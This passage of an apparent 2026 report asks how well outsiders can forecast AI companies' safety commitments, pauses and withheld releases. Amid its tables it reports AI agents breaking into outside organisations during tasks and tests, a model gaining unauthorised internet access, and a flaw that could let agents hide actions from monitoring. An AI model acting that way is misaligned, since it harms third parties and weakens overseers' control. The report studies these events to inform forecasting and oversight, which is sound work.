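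Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Membership counted directly towards at least one indicator, but each indicator is worth only about three points. A forecaster could probably use membership to predict how much a company discloses, but it is less clear whether membership predicts how safely the company behaves.

Even the outcomes are somewhat uncertain. Two researchers independently scored every pair and agreed on 76% of them, whereas random guessing at the same overall rate would have produced agreement about half the time. They disagreed partly because the promises were vague. For instance, the companies had committed to "protecting children", and Wang and colleagues had to decide what counted as doing so.

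### The Seoul commitments

The promise to publish a safety framework is much easier to check. Companies made it at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists sixteen original signatories, and four more companies joined later.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, keeps a list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It shows that twelve of the twenty companies had published a framework by December 2025. Six had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Zhang and colleagues count both as failures, bringing the total to eight failures out of twenty. Their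 paper, published in June 2026, uses the December count, which was still the latest full one.

At least 30% of the signatories missed the deadline for a promise that required only publishing a document. That doesn't mean 30% would also break a promise to pause. The companies that published include most of the leading American developers, which have more staff to write such documents. But a pause demands far more of a company than a document does, so the publication rate may overstate how often companies would keep harder promises.

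The signatories also agreed not to develop or deploy a model "if mitigations cannot be applied to keep risks below the thresholds". Each company sets its own thresholds, and outsiders would often not know whether it had crossed one.

### What outsiders can't see

Publishing a framework is disclosure, but a company can protect model weights, restrict staff access or stop a training run without telling the public. Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found no adequate public evidence, so some companies with a zero on weight security may have excellent security that they keep private to avoid helping thieves.

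A company can also describe a practice and not follow it. For example, xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) give this example in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and point out that without independent audits, outsiders cannot distinguish a careful company with sparse documents from a careless one with detailed documents.

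The promises that AI companies are known to have kept are mostly promises to disclose information. A forecasting model fitted to this record would predict what companies publish, and its scores would not include its errors about conduct that outsiders can't see.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic got 34%, OpenAI 33% and Cohere, at the bottom, 8%. A framework that combined the best existing answer to every criterion would have scored 54%. (SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%.)

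One criterion is whether the company has a clear policy of stopping development if its safeguards prove insufficient. Four companies scored 50%, and the other eight scored 25% or less. The table shows the four highest-scoring companies.

| Company | Pledge to stop | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Halt development at the Critical level until it has specified suitable safeguards | Doesn't cover withdrawing a model already in use |
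| Anthropic | Pause training of more capable models, and withdraw a released model as a last resort | Weaker wording for models already released |
| Meta | Stop development if safeguards fail | Applies only if the model would "uniquely enable" a threat |
| xAI | "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" | Only if the risks are "material and unjustifiable" |

xAI's clause predicts very little, since a company that "may" shut down a system is consistent with either outcome. Meta's clause depends on whether other tools could already do the same harm. Anthropic and OpenAI had also reserved the right to relax their requirements if a rival went ahead without similar safeguards, so a forecaster would need to predict the rival's behaviour too.

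None of the twelve companies sets a clear numerical standard for its safeguards, such as a maximum share of bypass attempts that may succeed. Stelling and colleagues conclude that vague commitments make company decisions hard to predict. They score each company's framework on what it contains, but they haven't tested whether companies with higher scores keep more of their promises.

### Anthropic activates ASL-3

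Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In May 2025, the policy required ASL-3 safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was below this threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.

The safeguards had to make such people "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit information" that would greatly help them cause a catastrophe. Anthropic also had to better protect the model's weights from theft. The rule allowed release with the safeguards in place, so a forecaster relying on it would have expected a pause only if they were missing.

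Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards, which strengthened the security of the weights and made the model harder to trick into giving dangerous answers. Zhang and colleagues report that the company had been unable to clearly rule out that the model had reached the weapons threshold in its safety policy. The policy predicted that Anthropic would add these safeguards. A forecaster who looked at the right indicator, how close the model was to the threshold, but expected Anthropic to withhold the model would have been wrong.

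An outsider could have made this forecast, because Anthropic had warned in February that its next model might need ASL-3 safeguards. Other companies behaved similarly. According to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

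However, Anthropic had changed the security standard shortly before applying it. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) dates version 2.2 of the policy to 14 May, eight days before the launch. The new version no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. A forecaster using the previous version would have correctly predicted ASL-3 safeguards but overestimated what they had to protect against.

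### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

The same version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause the training of more capable models if it couldn't meet the required safeguards. Under an escape clause, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's contribution to the risk would then be small.

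In February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its safety policy, which dropped the commitment to pause if safety measures were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Forecasting a pause under the new rule would require judging both whether Anthropic's safeguards are adequate and how large its lead is, and neither has an agreed public measure.

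Anthropic doesn't appear to have announced that its safeguards were inadequate before it dropped its pledge to pause, so outsiders never saw whether it would have paused. But anyone who used the pledge in 2025 to forecast Anthropic's behaviour in late 2026 would have relied on a rule that no longer existed by then.

Anthropic's stated reason was a collective action problem. If one developer stops while its rivals continue, only that developer loses out, and the dangerous capability may arrive anyway. The old escape clause already reflected this concern, so the change was at least partly foreseeable.

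METR helped Anthropic develop the original policy in 2023. METR's policy director called the revision further evidence that society is unprepared for catastrophic risks from AI. The director also worried about a "frog-boiling effect", in which risk could rise in small steps without ever reaching a fixed threshold where anyone had to stop. A pause by one company may achieve little, but a policy without a firm stopping point is less useful for predicting when a company will stop.

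### OpenAI classifies Astra as Critical

OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified suitable safeguards, and then to keep the risks low, whether or not it plans to release the model. It may release the model once the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risks of severe harm". So the framework predicted a halt of unknown length, then a release if OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough.

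On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra, which was then unreleased. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical classification, the first at that level. In expert-led tests, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer.

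The same post said the safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI restricted the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and added monitoring that can stop the model mid-task. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that these checks may also interrupt legitimate work. AFP reported that the rollout began on 3 September, two days after the classification.

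The release was consistent with the rule, and a careful reader of the framework would have expected one eventually. It is less clear whether OpenAI followed the halt clause. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and paused some training for two weeks, but it attributes that pause to a separate incident in which its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. It then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and restarted a large training run on 28 August.

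If Astra first reached the Critical level on the day OpenAI classified it, the safeguards were ready and there was nothing left to halt. If it reached that level in early August or before, the clause required a halt until OpenAI had specified the safeguards, and outsiders don't know exactly when it did so. The clause requires OpenAI only to specify the safeguards before development resumes, but another part of the framework requires working safeguards during development.

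An outsider also could not have calculated whether the safeguards were sufficient. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has further layers of protection for the requests the model doesn't refuse. But the framework sets no passing score, so a result of 91.5% could have justified either release or further delay.

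OpenAI's earlier rule might have been stricter. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model above "medium" risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) applied that limit to the risk remaining after safeguards, so OpenAI could still have released Astra under the old rule if it had judged the remaining risk to be medium or lower.

### Whether companies rewrite rules when they bind

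In the ASL-3 and Astra cases, each company added safeguards and released its model, as its policy allowed. The promises to stop have a weaker record. Anthropic removed its pledge, and outsiders can't fully check how OpenAI applied its halt clause. We might expect this pattern, since a company can keep selling its product after adding safeguards but not during a halt. But these are prominent cases at two companies, so we can't infer from them how often companies in general keep either kind of promise.

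Companies also tend to revise their policies around the time their models reach the policies' thresholds. xAI's draft framework had specific capability thresholds. Stelling and colleagues report that Grok 4 exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds and that xAI removed the thresholds from the final version, published in August 2025. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 18 August 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework as its models approached or reached the Critical thresholds. OpenAI still used the existing definition of Critical when it classified Astra two weeks later.

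Some revisions would fall close to a major decision by chance. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4, five of them since February 2026. But before the ASL-3 launch, Anthropic had made only three revisions in about 600 days, so a randomly chosen launch date would have had about a 4% chance of falling within eight days after one.

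The timing was therefore probably not a coincidence, but we can't infer the motive from it. A company about to apply a standard for the first time has good reason to check the details, and may find either that a requirement is badly written or that the company can't meet it. Stelling and colleagues note that outsiders can't easily tell legitimate adaptation from weakening without a record of changes and the reasons for them.

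OpenAI said it revised its Preparedness Framework in 2025 because it was releasing models more often, needed tests that could keep pace, and had learned from applying the first version. Critics focused on what the new text left open. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for safeguards against misuse. The commentary also described the Critical cyber threshold as extremely high. About sixteen months later, OpenAI announced that Astra had met it.

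The 2025 revision also removed persuasion from the capabilities that OpenAI tracks. The company planned to handle that risk through its terms of service and misuse monitoring. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found OpenAI's argument for the change unconvincing. After the change, a forecaster could no longer use a persuasion test to predict a safeguard under the framework, because the rule linking the two was gone.

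A published policy is most useful for short-term forecasts of which safeguards will accompany a release. A forecast for a year ahead depends heavily on whether the policy will be revised. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy lasted thirteen months, but no later version that has been replaced lasted more than about nine. Many revisions are minor, so a new version is more likely than a change to any particular clause.

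The California and New York laws on frontier models may make companies' promises more reliable. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's takes effect in January 2027, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. But companies can still revise their frameworks, and the fines give them a reason to promise less.

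Companies can also put their legal duties in a different document from their voluntary pledges. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices meet the California and EU rules, and Anthropic had published a similar compliance document in December 2025. A forecaster who expects the threat of a fine to make a company keep a promise first has to check which document contains the promise.

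## What has preceded pauses and withheld releases at AI companies

Forecasters can also look at what AI companies have paused or withheld, and at what outsiders knew beforehand. As early as 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for about nine months because it worried about misuse. But most known cases date from 2026.

The table below covers July 2025 to November 2026 and includes only cases where the company cited safety or security as a reason. The first entry comes from Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch* and concerns a model that anyone could download and run. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary, gives the dates for Mythos, the Anthropic model that is best at hacking. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the pause in internal access. Anthropic announced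 its August pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and Nolan (2026) covered it in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. ETV Bharat reported Meta's delay in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the halt to GPT-6.1 Astra.

The table mentions two stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns from a huge collection of text and other data. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, it attempts tasks and the developer rewards good results.

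| Date | Company | What it stopped or held back | How long | What preceded it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | OpenAI | Release of an open-weight model | Until August | No incident; a released model can't be recalled |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | General release of Mythos | Until June | Strong hacking capability |
| By 20 July | OpenAI | Internal access to a model built for long tasks | Until it had added safeguards | Failures during internal use |
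| July–August | OpenAI | RL training of models meant for release | Two weeks | Attack on Hugging Face by its agents; early test results for Astra |
| July–August | OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | The same |
| 7 August | OpenAI | Work on Astra that lacked stricter security, and its release | Release began 3 September | Early test results for Astra |
| August | Anthropic | External hacking evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Breaches of three organisations by its models |
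| By 15 September | Meta | Release of a Muse model | Unknown | Breach of another company by a Muse model |
| 20 September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model gained limited internet access |
| 28 September | OpenAI | October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended | Unauthorised behaviour in tests |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | No incident, according to Anthropic |
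| November | Anthropic | General release of some new models | Open-ended | Safeguards against misuse not yet good enough |

Seven of the twelve rows are about OpenAI, and three of those describe overlapping decisions from July and August, so the table contains fewer than twelve independent cases.

### Recording the cause

It's often unclear which indicator explains a pause. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) linked OpenAI's summer pause to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave two separate reasons, the attack and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level. Axios reported that OpenAI also described the new measures as part of a broader tightening of standards. A researcher could reasonably record the cause as an incident, a capability finding, or both.

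The choice affects how early an outsider could have made the forecast. OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the attack on 21 July and the Astra finding on 7 August, then announced the two-week pause on 18 August. But it had stopped some research runs immediately after the attack, and the public learned of the incident too late to predict that earlier pause.

Incident databases can make it hard to separate a pause from its cause. The OECD's AI incident monitor collects incidents from press articles. Its entry *OpenAI Pauses Astra AI Model Over Autonomous Cyberattack Risks* (2026) states that OpenAI paused development of the model, although some training and testing continued. The monitor also labels the episode as an incident or hazard. A researcher who took data on both pauses and incidents from entries like this one would find an incident with every pause, and incidents would seem to predict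 pauses perfectly.

Very short pauses are even harder to record. Under OpenAI's new monitoring rules, staff have 30 minutes to establish that a top-priority alert is false. If they can't, they should pause the activity. Such pauses may stop individual training runs quite often, and outsiders would rarely hear about them.

Even when a pause is well documented, outsiders may not learn that it has ended until weeks later. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI used the September pause to have teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, and repaired the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October. OpenAI disclosed this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so for three weeks nobody outside the company could have scored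 a forecast of when the pause would end.

### Incidents with no reported pause

To find out whether incidents predict pauses or withheld releases, we also need to look at incidents that weren't followed by either. The clearest example is from Google, which disclosed in September 2026 that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a security test in May. Google hasn't reported pausing any training or withholding a model as a result.

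Meta is harder to classify. It disclosed on 5 August that a Muse model had broken into another company during testing, and it doesn't appear to have reported a pause in training. But Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said in mid-September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. The incident may have contributed to the delay, or Meta may have had other reasons.

The next table counts company-quarters from January to November 2026 for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, treating October and November as a quarter. An incident means that the company disclosed for the first time that its AI had broken into outsiders' systems. A pause includes any delay or withheld release from the first table. The table counts each pause in the quarter it began or, if the start date is unknown, the quarter the company announced it.

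| | Pause | No pause |
|---|---|---|
| Incident disclosed | 3 (OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in July–September) | 1 (Google in July–September) |
| No incident disclosed | 2 (Anthropic in January–March and October–November) | 10 |

Companies paused something in 75% of the quarters with an incident and 17% of those without one. This association was fitted to a tiny sample, and the margins of error are very wide. If Meta's delay isn't counted as a pause, the 75% falls to 50%.

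The choice of companies also affects the result. If we added xAI and four Chinese developers and found no disclosed incidents or pauses at any of them, the lower row would have 2 pauses in 32 quarters, or 6%, and incidents would look like a much better predictor. But we would learn little from the new cases if those companies disclose less.

Counting individual incidents instead of quarters gives a very different result. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. If each notice concerned a separate incident, only a few percent of incidents led to a pause. Most were presumably minor, so a useful indicator would have to measure severity. Companies would need to publish enough detail for outsiders to judge it.

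### Why a list of pauses isn't enough

A forecaster needs to know how often a pause follows an incident, but a list of pauses shows only how often an incident came before a pause. In the table above, companies disclosed incidents in 3 of the 5 quarters with a pause (60%), compared with 4 of all 16 quarters (25%). If the rate were 60% across all quarters, we would expect 3 out of 5 by chance. We can make this comparison only because the table includes quarters without a pause.

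All four companies disclosed an incident between July and September 2026, so that quarter has no company without a disclosed incident to compare them with. The comparison has to use other quarters, when the companies had different models and may have looked less carefully for incidents.

Undisclosed events distort the table further. A company that pauses training has to give some explanation, which often means disclosing the incident, while a company that carries on can stay silent. Google disclosed its May incidents only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them. As an invented example, suppose companies have 40 incidents and pause after 10 of them. If they disclose all 10 of those incidents but only 10 of the other 30, the public record shows a pause rate of 50%, when the true rate is 25%.

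This affects every cell:

- Incidents followed by a pause make up too large a share of the known incidents.
- Incidents without a pause are missing, and their quarters look uneventful.
- Some pauses that seem to come from nowhere may have followed an incident that the company kept to itself.
- Quarters with neither an incident nor a pause include some in which the company paused quietly.

These errors bias the record in different directions. If a company discloses an incident and then pauses without announcing it, incidents will look less predictive of pauses than they are.

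Companies also find more incidents when they search for them. According to KTVU, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that its models had broken into three organisations. It announced this nine days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. A cautious company may both search harder and pause more readily, so disclosed incidents could correlate with pauses without causing them.

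A company may not notice some incidents. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found a weakness in OpenAI's internal systems that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified this.

### Race models

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how competition affects safety when several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so safety slows a team down. If the winner chose s = 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of causing no disaster.

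Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0. The number e measures enmity, from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

The model's solution is an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own. This equilibrium depends on what the n teams know. The formulas below apply until their values reach 1, the maximum.

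| What the teams know | Safety level in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even their own | μ / (n × e) |
| Only their own capability | c / (1 + e × (n − 1)) |
| Every team's capability | for the leader, (lead over the second team) / e |

In the first two cases, each team takes fewer precautions when it has more rivals. If μ and e are both 1 and nobody knows any capabilities, teams choose a safety level of 0.5 when there are two of them and 0.2 when there are five, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. When everyone knows every team's capability, more rivals usually mean a smaller lead, which lowers the leader's safety level. If e is 0.5, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.4, and one that is 0.1 ahead chooses 0.2.

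Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can make the race more dangerous. With two teams and μ and e both at 1, the winner's average safety level falls from 1/2 when teams know nothing about capabilities to 1/3 when they know their own, or each other's as well. A team that knows nothing chooses one safety level for every situation, but an informed team can cut precautions when it is weak or has a rival close behind. Under the formulas, complete ignorance is always the safest case, and which of the other two is safer depends on μ and e.

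The model suggests that a company is more likely to pause when it has a large lead, few serious rivals and little fear of them winning. It can't be used to estimate how likely a pause is, because nobody has measured e for an AI company and capability has no agreed unit that could be traded against safety. Nor can a safety level such as 0.4 be converted into a length of delay, such as six weeks. The model also assumes a single race in which the winner takes everything, while real companies release AI models repeatedly and can earn a lot of money in second place.

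Teams in the model can't make agreements. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists a joint pause when a model crosses a safety threshold as one way companies could avoid a race to the bottom. It argues that US antitrust law may discourage companies from working together like this, even where it would do good. Official guidance allowing such cooperation would therefore be a reasonable indicator for joint pauses, though no past cases show how much weight to give it.

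*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) calculates how much safety research a company would need to stay below a monthly limit on the risk of catastrophe. In its main scenario, the company must halve the risk from its final AI model almost six times, which would take at least 17 months if it devoted all its computing power to safety. The calculation uses inputs based on the AI Futures Project's judgments and treats the company's rival as a fixed deadline. It could help a regulator set a limit, but it doesn't estimate whether a company would choose to pause.

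No well-known statistical model has been fitted to AI companies' decisions to pause or withhold AI models. Under the guideline of ten events per predictor, the twelve rows in the first table are enough for such a model to use one indicator, but too few for even one if overlapping decisions are counted once.

### Rivals and revenue

*What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a LessWrong discussion from around mid-2026, shows why outsiders struggle to measure a company's lead. One participant tried to judge how close xAI was to the leading companies, but Epoch AI, which tracks model capabilities, hadn't evaluated xAI's latest model. The participant relied instead on indirect evidence, such as xAI selling much of its computing power to Anthropic, which a company close to the lead would be unlikely to do.

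The known cases fit the theory only loosely. Amodei later said that Anthropic had probably given up much of a several-month lead by holding back Mythos, which fits the idea that companies in the lead are better able to wait. But OpenAI delayed its open-weight model in the same week that the Chinese company Moonshot released a competing one, and a forecaster might have expected that release to speed OpenAI up.

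Anthropic's November delay also came in a close race. In the announcement, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei wrote that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter on the post suggested Anthropic worried less about rivals because OpenAI had lost a similar amount of time and Chinese companies were falling behind. If so, a pause at one company makes pauses at others more likely. The 2026 cases are compatible with this, but the companies were also responding to similar incidents.

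How much a company loses by pausing depends on how fast it is improving its models as well as on its lead. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, Anthropic would lose as much progress in a six-week delay as it would have lost in a twelve-week delay the year before.

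Investors may push a company to release models quickly, but a company with plenty of money can more easily wait. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed on the stock market on 19 November, and it announced the delay eleven days later. Its shares closed almost 16% higher that day, but Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy them the same day, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the news.

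Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October disclosed that the company had decided to delay pretraining a new model by more than a month, and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Investors and forecasters who read it would have known about the delay a month before the headlines. Prospectuses are also fairly trustworthy, since false statements in them carry legal risk.

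The delay may still have set Anthropic back less than it seems. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have moved on to the next stage anyway. Outsiders can't tell, because they never saw the original schedule. Anthropic also kept selling new products, including updated versions of two of its top models on 9 November. But Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic moved technical staff to safety work during the delay, which suggests that the delay did set it back at least somewhat.

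Government action is another possible indicator, but it rarely clearly preceded a pause or withheld release. When OpenAI delayed Astra, the US administration was developing a process for evaluating models before release and had briefed some companies that week. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI may have acted in anticipation of the new process, but its own test results explain the delay just as well.

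Companies' public positions were a poor guide to whether they would pause. In June 2026, Anthropic called for a global pause but, according to Tech Trenches, pledged to slow down only if every rival did too. By the end of August it had paused some of its training, and in the autumn it delayed pretraining without waiting for an agreement. Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A forecaster who took such statements literally could easily have failed to predict these smaller, temporary pauses.

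### A forecast on 1 July 2026

Suppose that on 1 July 2026, an outsider wanted to forecast which of the four companies would pause training or hold back a model by the end of September. The first table lists two such cases, OpenAI's open-weight model and Mythos, in the previous four quarters. Two cases in 16 company-quarters is a base rate of 12.5% per company per quarter.

The incident indicator would not have raised this, because none of the break-ins in KTVU's list was public yet, although Google's had already happened. In February, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause, and its position in June suggested it wouldn't slow down alone.

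Test results were more useful, at least for OpenAI. Its framework required a halt at the Critical level, and the Mythos case showed that a company might hold back a model with strong hacking skills. As an invented example, suppose a forecaster saw a 30% chance that an OpenAI model would approach the Critical level by September, and an 80% chance of a pause if it did. Together these give a 24% chance of a pause, which raises the forecast for OpenAI to about a third when combined with the base rate.

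Three of the four companies then held something back. A forecast of 12.5% for each would have had a Brier score of 0.58, worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. If the companies' decisions were independent, the base rate would imply less than a 1% chance that three or more would hold something back. They probably weren't independent, because one company's incident can lead the others to review their own systems.

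Pauses in training were even harder to foresee. The table has none in the year before July, so the base rate was zero, yet OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training that summer. Adding one imaginary "yes" and one "no", a common correction when an event has never occurred, raises the estimate to 1 in 18, or about 6% per company.

A forecaster who updated on 1 August would have known about the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic and could have raised the forecasts for both. But KTVU's list contains no break-in disclosed before July, so there was no record of how companies respond to one, and the forecaster would have had to guess how much weight to give the incidents.

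## How accurate people, markets and language models are on the same questions

A person forecasting an AI law can use anything, including a committee chair's voting record, a leaked draft or a remark the governor made at a conference. A language model with web search can do much the same. An indicator model uses only a few numbers, so we normally expect it to be less accurate. It is worth having if it comes close and costs much less, or if combining it with the other forecasts improves them.

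Averaging two forecasts helps most when they disagree. Suppose a crowd gives a bill a 40% chance of passing and an indicator model gives it 20%. If the bill fails, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, an average of 0.10, while the combined forecast of 30% has an error of 0.09. If the bill passes, the average error is 0.50 and the combined forecast's is 0.49. Either way, the combined forecast's error is 0.01 below the average, which is the square of half the gap between the two forecasts. The combined forecast can still be less accurate than the better of the two, so adding a weak model to a good crowd can do harm.

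### Metaculus's record on AI

Metaculus is a website that collects and combines forecasts from thousands of people. In 2023, it analysed its AI questions with known outcomes, including 64 yes-or-no questions that 2,052 people had forecast. The site's main forecast, a median that favours recent predictions, had a Brier score of 0.207. A second version, which gives more weight to people with good records and pushes the result towards 0% or 100%, scored 0.182.

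Metaculus wrote the analysis in reply to a claim that its AI forecasts were "near chance". That claim relied on a score of 0.237 from only some of the questions. Metaculus pointed out that answering 50% every time scores 0.25, and that even perfect probabilities don't produce a low score when the events are uncertain. If an event has a 40% chance, the best possible forecast has an expected score of 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24. In Metaculus's simulation, a forecaster whose probabilities were exactly right would still have scored worse than 0.207 on these questions nearly a quarter of the time.

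The critics were wrong to compare the record with coin-flipping, but 50% is a weak baseline. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, about 70% of the site's questions turn out "no", so someone who answered 30% every time would score about 0.21. If the AI questions were typical, the main forecast was hardly better than this, and the weighted version was about 13% better.

Forecasters did better on 88 questions with numerical answers, such as a date or an amount. The score for these questions is the Brier score averaged over every possible threshold ("will it be above 10?", "above 11?" and so on). The crowd scored 0.096, clearly better than the 0.172 for spreading the probability evenly over the allowed range, though an even spread is easy to beat.

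This analysis also covered hardware, funding and model capabilities, and Metaculus didn't score the questions about laws separately. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, a newer record with the same limitation, reports that people who forecast 2025 were about right on benchmark scores, underestimated revenue growth and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. Public concern and company revenue are plausible indicators for decisions about AI, so a model that needed their values for the next year would have had these errors in its inputs.

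### Questions about laws

Metaculus published *Regulation of AI*, a series of 42 questions, in August 2023. The series page gives no overall score, so the evidence on the accuracy of policy forecasts comes from individual questions.

Forecasters' last forecast was 99% that the EU AI Act would regulate general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT (*Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?*, Beck, Aldred and Morrison, 2023). This was one of the clearest successes, but EU negotiators had agreed on such rules in December 2023, seven months before the question closed. The 99% shows that forecasters had read the news, but it is little evidence of what they expected when the question opened in October.

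In autumn 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 1% chance that the US would pass a federal bill on AI regulation before 2026. Congress had already passed the Take It Down Act that spring, which makes it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes without the subject's consent. The forecasters evidently assumed that this law didn't count. If it does, their forecast was almost as wrong as possible. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked a similar question about whether the federal government would enact legislation that substantively regulates AI or authorizes its regulation. To count, a bill had to explicitly regulate AI systems, models or development.

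Another question, Metaculus' *Will the US or California require licenses to train large AI models* (2023), had a forecast of 10%. Neither the US nor California introduced a licence before the deadline at the end of 2025. The crowd was right to be sceptical, but anyone who assumed that most proposals fail would have reached the same view.

Long-range forecasts are harder to judge because they change before anyone can score them. In August 2025, the crowd gave a 35% chance that the federal government would require safety checks for AI models by January 2029, according to a Metaculus question about that forecast (2025). By October, the crowd's estimate had fallen to 25%.

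### The 2023 workshop

In spring 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that had just called for a six-month pause in AI development, brought together about 20 professional forecasters and AI experts. According to *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023), the organisers wrote four scenarios for the world in 2030, and experts listed and ranked the developments that would push the world towards each. The organisers then wrote questions about policies related to the top twenty or so of these indicators.

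The participants combined the indicators by judgment, without fitted weights. Each forecast is the median of only five or six people's answers on average, and Aldred warns that the numbers are not very stable.

The participants thought the US was unlikely to take "meaningful" action before 2027, defined as action that would noticeably reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. The table compares their main policy forecasts, and two forecasts about companies and politicians, with what happened.

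| Event | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| US limits on computing capacity by 2027 | 15% | None before 2026 |
| Compulsory reporting of large training runs by 2026 | 15% | Ordered in October 2023, revoked in January 2025 |
| US rule by 2027 against software access that lets models improve themselves | 7% | None known |
| That rule and US export controls on language models, both by 2027 | 5% | None known |
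| Compulsory usage tracking in AI chips by 2028 | 7% | Still open |
| US–China treaty on large training runs by 2030 | 16% | Still open |
| Three of the largest AI companies jointly commit to limit development or deployment before 2027 | 50% | Arguably yes, in May 2024 |
| Both candidates meaningfully discuss AI in a 2024 US presidential debate | 40% | No |

The outcome for computing limits comes from Metaculus' *US restricts compute before 2026?*, which resolved "no".

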